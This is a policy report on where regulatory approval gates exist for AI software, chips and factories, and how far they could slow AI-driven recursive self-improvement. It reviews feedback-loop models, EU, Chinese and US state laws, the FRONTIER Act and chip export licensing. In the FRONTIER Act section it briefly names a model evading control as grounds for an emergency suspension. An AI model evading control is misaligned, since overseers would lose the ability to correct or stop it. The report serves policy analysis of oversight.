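# Which technology sectors need regulatory approval, and how far that would slow rapid AI progress

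## Kinds of approval, and the loops through which AI could speed up its own progress

Regulatory approval is permission that a company must get from a public authority before it may build, export, sell or use something. Drug makers have needed such approval for most of a century, while software firms mostly have not. Artificial intelligence (AI) is partly like both industries. An AI model is software, but it runs on chips from a few very expensive factories, in data centres that need land and a great deal of electricity. Some of its uses, such as driving a car or reading an X-ray, are in fields that governments have long supervised.

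Approval matters more now that AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. According to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems wrote over 80% of the approved code at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. If better AI builds better AI, progress could become very fast, though waiting for official approval might slow it.

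How far approval requirements slow AI progress depends less on the number of rules than on where they apply. Here, a gate is a legal requirement to get permission before building, exporting, releasing or using something. Suppose a hospital has to wait a year for a regulator to clear a diagnostic program built on a new model. The model's developer can still use the model for AI research from the day training ends. Even much stricter rules for the hospital would not slow that research. A single gate on the research itself would, because each new model would bring another wait.

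### Four regimes, from strictest to loosest

The strictest regime is prior approval, or a licence. *Certified Safe* (2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator agrees on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. The paper proposes applying this system to frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Prescription medicines already need this kind of approval. American law has required drug makers to submit evidence of safety since 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The regulator at first had only 60 days to refuse a drug. Amendments in 1962 made approval slower and more demanding by giving the regulator 180 days and adding clinical trials for effectiveness as well as safety.

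A filing requirement is a duty to register with an authority or inform it. For example, a company that sells shampoo in the European Union must enter the product in an official database before the first sale, but does not have to wait for a reply. Some authorities can reject a filing, and the requirement then works much like a licence, even if the statute calls it something else.

Under self-certification, the maker declares that a product meets the rules, and the authority checks only afterwards, if at all. For example, a manufacturer selling electric kettles in Europe tests the design, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. The EU calls the process of showing that a product meets the rules "conformity assessment". The maker may do this alone for many products, but some riskier ones require an outside body to take part, so the maker has to wait for that body's decision.

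Liability after harm is the least strict form of control, because it doesn't require firms to wait for approval. Nobody needs a licence to sell a hammer, but a buyer injured by a loose hammer head can sue. The prospect of paying damages may make a firm more careful, and *Certified Safe* treats negligence liability as an extra cost of taking risks with AI.

Self-certification also takes time for testing and paperwork, but the maker controls that work and could speed it up with plenty of cheap AI labour. A regulator's decision is harder for outsiders to speed up. For the speed of AI progress, then, the important distinction is whether the rules let the company or an authority set the pace.

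### Where in the AI chain a gate can stand

The chain begins with inputs: chips, sites and power. A government can require an export licence, which is permission to send controlled goods, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country or person. It can also require a building or environmental permit for a data centre, or approval to connect the site to the electricity grid.

At the next stage, training, *Certified Safe* proposes a regulatory check for any model whose planned training would use more computation than some large threshold. The developer would have to submit details of the model, a timetable and estimates of how its capabilities will progress, and the regulator would verify agreed safety and security measures before training could start. During training, the developer and regulator would agree on the requirements the model must meet. After training, the developer would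 run the experiments that determine whether it may deploy the model.

Internal use is a developer's use of its own model after training, including for AI research, before or without public release. Regulators can also require approval for public release, or later, for use in a regulated trade such as medicine or aviation.

Internal use is the easiest of these points to miss, because most familiar licensing systems cover products on sale. The early licensing proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguished a licence to develop a model from a licence to deploy it widely, but acknowledged that developers blur the two when they use models in-house and test them on a small scale before launch. A licence for wide deployment alone would therefore come too late to affect that use. Enforcement is also awkward. *Certified Safe* puts unsanctioned deployment, for instance inside the company,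 first in its list of challenges. Inspectors can't check what runs on a developer's research computers by buying it, as they can with products sold in shops.

Existing rules on internal use mostly require developers to provide information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds the most explicit ones in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, under which large frontier developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send regulators confidential quarterly summaries. After filing a summary, a developer can carry on without waiting for a response. The EU's AI Act is less clear about internal use, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out a reading on which research and testing before internal use arguably fall outside the Act. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider going further, with outside evaluation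 before internal deployment and safety measures as a condition of continued development. The safety condition would be a true gate, and so would outside evaluation if a bad result could stop the deployment.

### Three loops with different delays

Which of these points matter for self-reinforcing progress depends on how AI could improve itself. The most useful account of this comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. Its March 2025 paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill), distinguishes three feedback loops.

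In the software loop, AI improves AI software. For example, a model finds a better training algorithm or produces better training data, and developers use the improvement to train the next model, which is a better researcher and finds the next improvement. This loop needs no new hardware. The main delay is training a new frontier model, which takes about three months by one estimate. Some improvements, such as fine-tuning a finished model or giving it better tools, avoid this delay and take much less time. Eighteen months after that estimate, Chan and colleagues put training runs at three months or more and noted that developers can use an improved system in research almost immediately.

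In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips by taking over the intellectual work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Developers use the better chips to train and run better AI, which then designs the next chips. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but a few new chips change little. Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many as already exist would take roughly a year, using the growth of Nvidia's AI chip revenue as a proxy for the growth of the stock. The wait could be shorter if a larger share of the new chips went to frontier training. It would be longer for an improvement in ASML's machines, because companies would first have to build and install the new machines.

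The chip production loop increases the number of chips. AI and robots do all the work of making chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories. The extra chips are used to train and run more and better AI, which designs better robots. This loop is the slowest because a new chip factory takes years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect automation to arrive in the same order. Software research is entirely digital, and AI developers can learn from their own workflows. Chip research depends on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that experts at other firms pass on through apprenticeship. Chip production needs advanced robotics, where progress has been comparatively slow.

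An approval requirement that adds six months would triple a three-month turn of a loop but lengthen a three-year turn by only a sixth. The authors expect better AI to shorten technical delays, for example by finding quicker ways to build factories, but a waiting period set by statute stays the same until someone amends the statute.

The philosopher Toby Ord supports this point with a proof in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). He calls the time for one trip around a feedback loop its generation time, and proves that capability cannot grow to infinity by a finite date if the generation time never falls below some fixed minimum, however large the gain on each trip. A compulsory review of every new model could set such a minimum if developers had no way of improving their models between reviews. Even then, the review would only weakly limit growth, which can still be faster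 than exponential with a fixed generation time.

### Whether the loops accelerate

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that most technologies feed back into their own production in some way, but that diminishing returns or bottlenecks can prevent an explosion. Davidson and colleagues therefore ask whether, after full automation, each advance in capability would come sooner than the one before. It would if doubling the research input more than doubled the output, which economists express as a returns parameter, r, greater than 1.

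They put the odds that a loop would accelerate by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The odds rise to 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three, though they call all these numbers very rough. The evidence is uneven. The figures for software and chip technology are based on past gains in efficiency and in computing power per dollar, which human researchers achieved and which may not continue at the same rate once AI does the work. The figure for chip production rests more on the simple argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in robot design would make the loop accelerate.

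The odds also assume no "human bottlenecks" such as regulation or conflict, and the paper acknowledges that the overall likelihood is lower. Leaving out regulation matters most for chip production, which has the best odds of the three loops but also the most to build, and so the most permits to wait for. The software loop has the worst odds and involves very little that would need planning approval.

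An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capability driven by one or more of the loops. Definitions differ on how rapid the growth must be. Chan and colleagues mean years of advances made in months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. Davidson and colleagues set no threshold. The looser sense is more useful for a question about regulation, because a delay of a few months would matter to governments and competitors long before capability approached any mathematical limit.

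How much the physical gates matter depends on whether software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. Davidson and colleagues estimate, with wide uncertainty, that software efficiency could rise by about 12 orders of magnitude (a factor of a trillion) before it met physical limits. If the software loop accelerates and much of that gain is possible, AI could advance a very long way before anyone needed a permit for a new factory. If the loop stalls, further acceleration has to come from chips and factories, and would start slowly.

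The software loop may be an intermediate case, because researchers test new software ideas by running experiments on chips. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if those experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier training runs grow. Chan and colleagues consider it unsettled whether they do. If they do, a delayed export licence or power connection would slow the software loop too, even though neither applies directly to software.

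### The industrial explosion

The chip production loop is one part of a possible industrial explosion, meaning very rapid growth of physical production once robots can build more robots and factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers, a second in which robot factories run without them, and a distant third of molecular-scale machines. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. With today's physical technology and abundant AI labour to control it, the first doubling in the robot-factory stage might take on the order of a year. One estimate compares the annual output of American manufacturing with the value of its equipment and buildings, and another is based on how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its own cost. Both are back-of-the-envelope calculations in what Forethought labels a rough research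 note, and the appendix concludes with a looser "few years". Neither calculation accounts for permits. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster if they are more willing to ignore environmental rules. If so, an approval requirement in one country could shift growth to other countries as well as delay it.

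### Which gates could touch which loop

Gates on public release and on use in a regulated trade are outside all three loops and affect them mainly through money. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economic feedback in which higher output pays for further research. A developer that cannot sell its best model may therefore have less to spend on the next one, though investors can cover the gap for a time. The table lists the gates that could affect each loop more directly, whether or not any country has them today.

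| Loop | Main delay without regulation | Gates that could touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a model; much less to improve a finished one | Permission to train; permission for internal use; chip export licences, data-centre permits and power connections if research needs ever more computing |
| Chip technology | Many months to print a useful stock of new chips | Export licences for chip-making machines, design software and technical knowledge; permits to alter a factory |
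| Chip production | Years to build a factory | Construction and environmental permits; power connections; export licences for factory equipment; approval rules for robots and machinery |

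## What the law requires of software and AI models

No major software or AI law now in force in the United States, the European Union or China requires permission to train a new model or to use it internally for research. Several do require permission when a product reaches patients, passengers or the general public. A bill before the US Congress would let the government halt training or internal use in an emergency.

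### Ordinary software and its exceptions

In the US and the EU, a programmer can sell an accounting program as soon as it is written, without any authority reviewing it first. Privacy and consumer law still apply, and a customer may sue if the program loses their records. Most code for AI research, such as training code, data-cleaning tools and programs that schedule experiments, also needs no prior approval, whether a person or an AI model writes it.

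The exceptions depend on the software's purpose or destination. In the United States, software becomes a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded hospital billing programs, general fitness apps and some tools that advise doctors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts the rest by risk. Makers of most moderate-risk software must notify the FDA at least 90 days before sale and show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They can't sell it until the agency agrees. High-risk devices need full approval, for which the statute allows 180 days. The wait is often longer because the time the maker spends answering the agency's questions doesn't count.

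Developers may retrain an AI model many times a year, so requiring a new application for every significant change would suit AI badly. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the product. The maker of a program that spots lung tumours, for example, can then retrain it on new scans without applying again, as long as the changes stay within the plan. In the EU, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from an outside organisation called a notified body. Both systems cover the medical product but not the general-purpose model it may run on.

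Approval is slower for aircraft software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of a whole aircraft or engine, and the maker has to show that the software in it is safe. Makers usually do this by following DO-178C, an industry standard that grades software from level A, where a fault could bring the aircraft down, to level E, where a fault has no effect on safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives. Its makers must trace the code back to written requirements, which is hard for a neural network because its behaviour comes from many learned numbers. The FAA has no deadline for certifying a design, but an application for a large airliner stays valid for five years, which gives some idea of how long certification is expected to take.

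An American firm may write encryption software and sell it at home without approval, but exports fall under the Export Administration Regulations. For most commercial products, the exporter classifies the software itself and sends the Commerce Department a yearly report. For more sensitive products, such as code-breaking tools, it must file a classification request with the department. It can generally ship to private customers 30 days after filing, unless the department puts the request on hold, but some sales to foreign governments need an individual licence.

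### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require almost every product with digital elements sold in the EU, from baby monitors to word processors, to meet cybersecurity rules and carry the CE mark. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and its rules for outside assessment bodies have applied since 11 June 2026. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

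Most products will need only self-certification. The Act sets stricter rules for two classes of "important" products. Class I includes operating systems, web browsers and password managers. Their makers may self-certify only if they fully apply a recognised European standard, and otherwise need an outside assessment. Class II includes firewalls and hypervisors, which are programs that let one computer run several operating systems. These products need an outside assessment even if they meet such a standard. The exception is free and open-source products in either class, whose makers can self-certify if they publish the technical documentation. For a short list of critical products, such as smart cards, the Commission can require a European security certificate.

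Under the class I rule, delays by standards bodies could create an approval requirement. For example, if no recognised standard for browsers exists in December 2027, every commercial browser maker will have to wait for an outside assessment. The Act sets no deadline for the assessor's decision.

AI developers use hypervisors and similar class II software to share out the computers in a data centre. A slow assessment could delay a supplier's new version. A developer that writes its own version for internal use doesn't need an assessment, because it isn't putting a product on the market. The Act could delay some research tools in Europe, but it doesn't require approval for the research itself.

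### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for particular uses of AI. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

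The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models and order companies to withdraw them from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These penalties may make a company think hard before it releases a model, but it doesn't need the Commission's approval to do so.

During training, the Act requires only that a developer notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends, but training can continue in the meantime.

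The doubt about internal use arises because the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Under its preamble, the duties should also not apply to a developer's own model if the developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But according to the same passage, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Lawyers can therefore argue either way about whether the duties cover an unreleased frontier model used only for AI research. The answer matters a lot for transparency but would have little effect on the speed of AI progress, because the duties are to assess risks, reduce them and report incidents.

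The Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by use. One group covers AI used in listed fields such as hiring, credit and policing. AI research is not on the list. The other group covers AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. An amendment in 2026 postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. Even then, a company selling a program that ranks job applicants will do its own assessment. Some biometric systems will need assessment by an outside body, as will AI in products that already need it under other EU laws.

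### China's filing rules

Of the three jurisdictions, China sets the strictest conditions for public release, although the law describes them as a security assessment and an algorithm filing rather than an approval. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required both for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots.

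In practice, the company tests its model and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which reviews the file before passing it to the national office. Under a technical standard from February 2024, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. The filing requirement works as a licence, because the company can't lawfully open the service to the public until the authorities accept the filing, and they may send the company back to do more work first.

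The Interim Measures set no deadline for reviewing a large model, although the older rules on algorithm filing give regulators 30 working days to handle a complete file. Practitioners commonly estimate that the whole process takes three to six months, depending on the province and the quality of the file. The Cyberspace Administration had counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, an increase of about 15 a month. The process therefore seems to delay each new service more than it blocks releases in general.

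The Interim Measures expressly exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer waiting for its chatbot filing can therefore use the same model to write training code for its successor in the meantime.

### American state laws

In the United States, the states have written the binding rules on frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold for systemic risk. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time it is released, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027,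 is similar but allows 72 hours for incident reports and requires large developers to register with the state.

Both laws cover internal use of models through the confidential risk summaries that Kwon and Casper describe, but the duty to follow a published framework constrains companies more. If a company has promised not to use a dangerous model internally until certain safeguards are in place, it could be fined for breaking that promise. But the company decides what to promise, and can revise the promise if it publishes its reasons.

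Illinois goes further with SB 315. The main difference from the laws in California and New York is that it requires independent third-party audits, according to *A View from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An audit can expose a company that ignores its own framework, but it isn't a licence.

Milder rules than these have met opposition. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House said it was "categorically opposed" and the bill died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broader 2024 AI Act with a law based on giving notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy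 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). If publishing a safety plan is this contentious, a state licence for training would presumably meet much stronger opposition.

### The White House Accord

The Hyperdimensional newsletter post *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* observed early in 2026 that there were no specific federal legal constraints on what developers could do with AI systems that had helped to build themselves. The post did not support such rules yet, on the grounds that policymakers were unlikely to design them well. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December.

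The federal government instead has a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists the Accord's four layers: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The note describes both the Accord and the earlier Executive Order 14409 as part of the administration's voluntary alternatives to comprehensive regulation.

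The companies keep control of the timetable and much of the content. The Accord specifies no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The heads of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

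Officials and the signatories set some dates on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place, and to announce how it will introduce its controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. None of these milestones requires government approval for a training run.

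The Accord could still gain legal force indirectly. A company that breaks a public promise may face a claim for deceptive practices, and customers may write the four layers into their contracts. Arnold & Porter also expect that courts and insurers could come to treat the layers as the industry's standard of reasonable care. The Accord suggests that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If Congress did so, audits would become compulsory, but companies would still not need a licence.

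### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill that comes closest to regulating the software loop. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties fall on large developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and very large ones, which have spent at least $10 billion. Both definitions also include revenue thresholds.

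One clause requires a company to make a filing, but not to get approval, before it trains a model. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, and the company renews it once a year or when those details change. The clause requires no information about the model's abilities and gives officials no express power to refuse a completed statement. A company could prepare the statement in days. The specific penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is small for a large developer, although the Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance.

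Each large developer would also need a framework for deciding whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. The company would make both decisions itself, under minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department. It would send the department a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months, unless the two agreed on another schedule.

Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation to examine their safety practices, including those for internal use, and report at least every six months. The verifier would need a federal licence, but the developer would not. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it was responding to the recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. The bill doesn't require the developer to suspend work during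 those three weeks. But it lets Commerce write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory, so a future administration might be able to use that power to impose stricter requirements.

The power to stop work is in the emergency section, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last for 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million each per day. Unless it provided otherwise, an order would also cover versions of the model that the developer had modified by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

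A provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days, longer than the roughly three months it takes to train a frontier model. That would seriously interrupt the software loop at the company concerned. But the Secretary would need evidence of a specific danger. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident would also have to involve help with weapons, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Very rapid progress alone would not meet that test. The bill would also limit federal power by making this emergency power the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

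### Proposals on AI that builds AI

According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan's new version of the bill would also cover recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to create its own successors largely without people. Developers would have to disclose such work and have it audited. This is the most direct attempt so far to bring that process under federal law, but the details are missing. Trahan published a summary on 19 November without the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

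The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has also proposed that companies disclose AI's role in building new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Under the proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a federal testing centre would track how well AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves. Officials could request a company's own estimates of how much development work proceeds without human review, but participation would be voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

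The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of covered models to report certain discoveries within seven days, including evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI without human help, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours. The company could keep using the model throughout. Such reports might give Congress a reason to require approval later, but passing a law takes months, and each cycle of AI helping to build more powerful AI may take only three months.

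None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first, although its sponsors can introduce it again in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's rewrite would instead preserve state laws that are more protective, which could allow a state to require permission where the federal government did not.

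The table shows how each regime affects the software loop. A "no" in the last column means the regime neither delays training or internal research use nor requires reports on either.

| Jurisdiction and text | Act covered | Regime | Time limit | Touches the software loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and EU: ordinary software | Writing and selling | No prior approval | None | No |
| US: medical software | Sale for a medical purpose | Gate for most moderate-risk and high-risk products | 90 or 180 days on paper | No |
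| US: aircraft software | Use in a certified aircraft | Gate, as part of the aircraft's approval | No deadline for the FAA | No |
| US: encryption | Export | Self-classification, a 30-day wait or an export licence | 30 days for a classification request | No |
| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | Sale of digital products | Mostly self-certification; outside assessment for some | No deadline for the assessor; main rules from 11 December 2027 | No |
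| EU: AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing on the market; crossing 10^25 operations | Filing and continuing duties | Notice within two weeks | Notice only; duties during internal use disputed |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | Sale or use in listed fields and products | Mostly self-certification | Rules apply from December 2027 and August 2028 | No |
| China: generative AI measures | Opening a service to the public | Filing that works as a licence | No deadline for model review; often three to six months | No |
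| California: SB 53 | Release and internal use | Publication and filing | Risk summaries every three months | Reporting only |
| New York: RAISE Act | Release and internal use | Registration, publication and filing | Incident reports within 72 hours | Reporting only |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Frontier developers' safety practices | Transparency duties and outside audits | No approval period | No gate |
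| US: White House Accord | Training and deployment | Voluntary controls and audits | Milestones on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Monitoring only |
| US: FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | Development, release and internal use | Filing, audits and emergency orders | Orders last 45 or 90 days; final orders renewable | Yes, if an emergency order suspends the work |

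## What the law requires of chips and computing equipment

A company can design an AI chip without government approval. Before it sells a computer built around the chip, it has to test the computer for radio interference and electrical safety. The company mostly controls this process, which usually takes weeks. Exporting the chip can require a licence. Leaving aside permits for chip factories, this is the only strict approval requirement for AI hardware.

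### Designing a chip

The United States, the European Union and China don't require approval for a chip design, whether engineers or an AI system produce it. American export law can still affect the work when foreigners take part. If a firm in California shows controlled chip technology to an employee who is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence, the law treats that as an export to China, and the firm may need a licence first. The firm wouldn't need a licence to have an AI system do the same job on its own computers.

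The law has more effect when the design goes to a factory. Most designers of advanced chips use a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan. In 2024 analysts found silicon made by TSMC in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that American rules barred from ordering it. A few months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export licensing agency, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule makes factories presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they have good grounds to think otherwise, such as BIS's approval of the designer.

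A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 leaves factories fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Designers can still qualify as "authorized" without individual approval, but only if they are headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States. Israel is not among those countries, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved. For example, a factory may need a licence to deliver chips designed by a start-up in Tel Aviv. Nvidia and AMD have been on the approved list since 2025, so the rule slows newcomers more than the companies most likely to drive the chip technology loop.

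### Selling a computer at home

Any fast digital circuit can interfere with radio signals. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) controls this through equipment authorisation. Most servers and plug-in graphics cards can use one of its two routes, the supplier's declaration of conformity. The maker measures the emissions, keeps the results and names a responsible company in the United States. The maker sends the FCC nothing unless the agency asks, and can start selling the day it finishes the tests.

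Devices designed to transmit radio signals, such as a laptop with Wi-Fi, need certification. An accredited laboratory tests the device, and a private body recognised by the FCC reviews the results and issues the approval. Testing for a declaration often takes a week or two, while certification commonly takes one to two months. Many makers save time by buying a Wi-Fi module that is already certified.

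No federal agency approves servers for electrical safety before sale. But workplace rules generally require employers to use electrical equipment that a recognised laboratory, such as UL, has tested, so data-centre operators expect servers to carry a laboratory's mark. The testing usually takes several weeks.

In the EU, the CE mark on an ordinary server covers both electrical safety and interference, and the maker can self-certify. Radio equipment needs assessment by an outside body only if the maker has not fully applied the recognised European standards. Laboratory testing takes about as long as in the United States.

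These checks hardly slow AI progress. A chip company can test an early batch of servers while the factory makes the rest, and it takes about a year to make enough new chips to match the existing stock. However, the FCC's procedure is a barrier for some Chinese companies. Since February 2023, the agency has refused to authorise new telecoms equipment from Huawei and several others on national security grounds.

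### How an American export licence works

The exporter first checks whether the item is on the Commerce Department's control list. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is nearly 16,000. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, as do some slower chips that have high computing power for their area.

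The rules also cover many chips that never enter the United States. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and shipped to Shanghai needs an American licence because it was made with American technology. In December 2024 BIS extended this requirement to more foreign-made goods and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor*, 2024).

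The next step is to check the destination. The first chip controls, in October 2022, targeted China. A year later the government extended them to 43 countries, partly to stop Chinese buyers from using middlemen, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Germany and Japan, for example, can normally receive the same chips without a licence.

The exporter must then check who the customer is. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese, because the rules depend on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. A customer on the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist, may need a licence even for goods that anyone else could buy without one.

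If a licence is necessary, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy. They have 30 days to respond, and disagreements go to committees of more senior officials. A 1995 executive order requires the government to decide within 90 days or refer the case to the president, but time spent waiting for answers from the exporter doesn't count. In fiscal year 2023, the average application took 38 days.

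Controversial cases take much longer. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, an older AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Review and licensing had taken more than half a year, according to an Nvidia spokesperson cited in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford, 2026). A software loop whose main delay is a three-month training run could repeat at least twice in that time.

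BIS can also attach conditions. Its January 2026 rule for chips in the H200's class capped sales to China at half of the same product's American sales and required testing by an independent laboratory in the United States. The government also wanted 25% of the revenue, as The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* recounts.

Companies affected by a licence can try to shape its terms. Nvidia's top lawyer told a congressional committee that the Commerce Department had shared its proposed licence conditions with the company in early 2026. Nvidia then collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance and passed on their position to American officials, according to the committee's summary, as reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). It's not clear whether the department accepted any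 of the changes.

### Chips approved but not shipped

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that are normally confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

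The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies since January 2025, but being listed doesn't by itself stop BIS from granting a licence.

If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and supporting equipment, all the approved chips together would use about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

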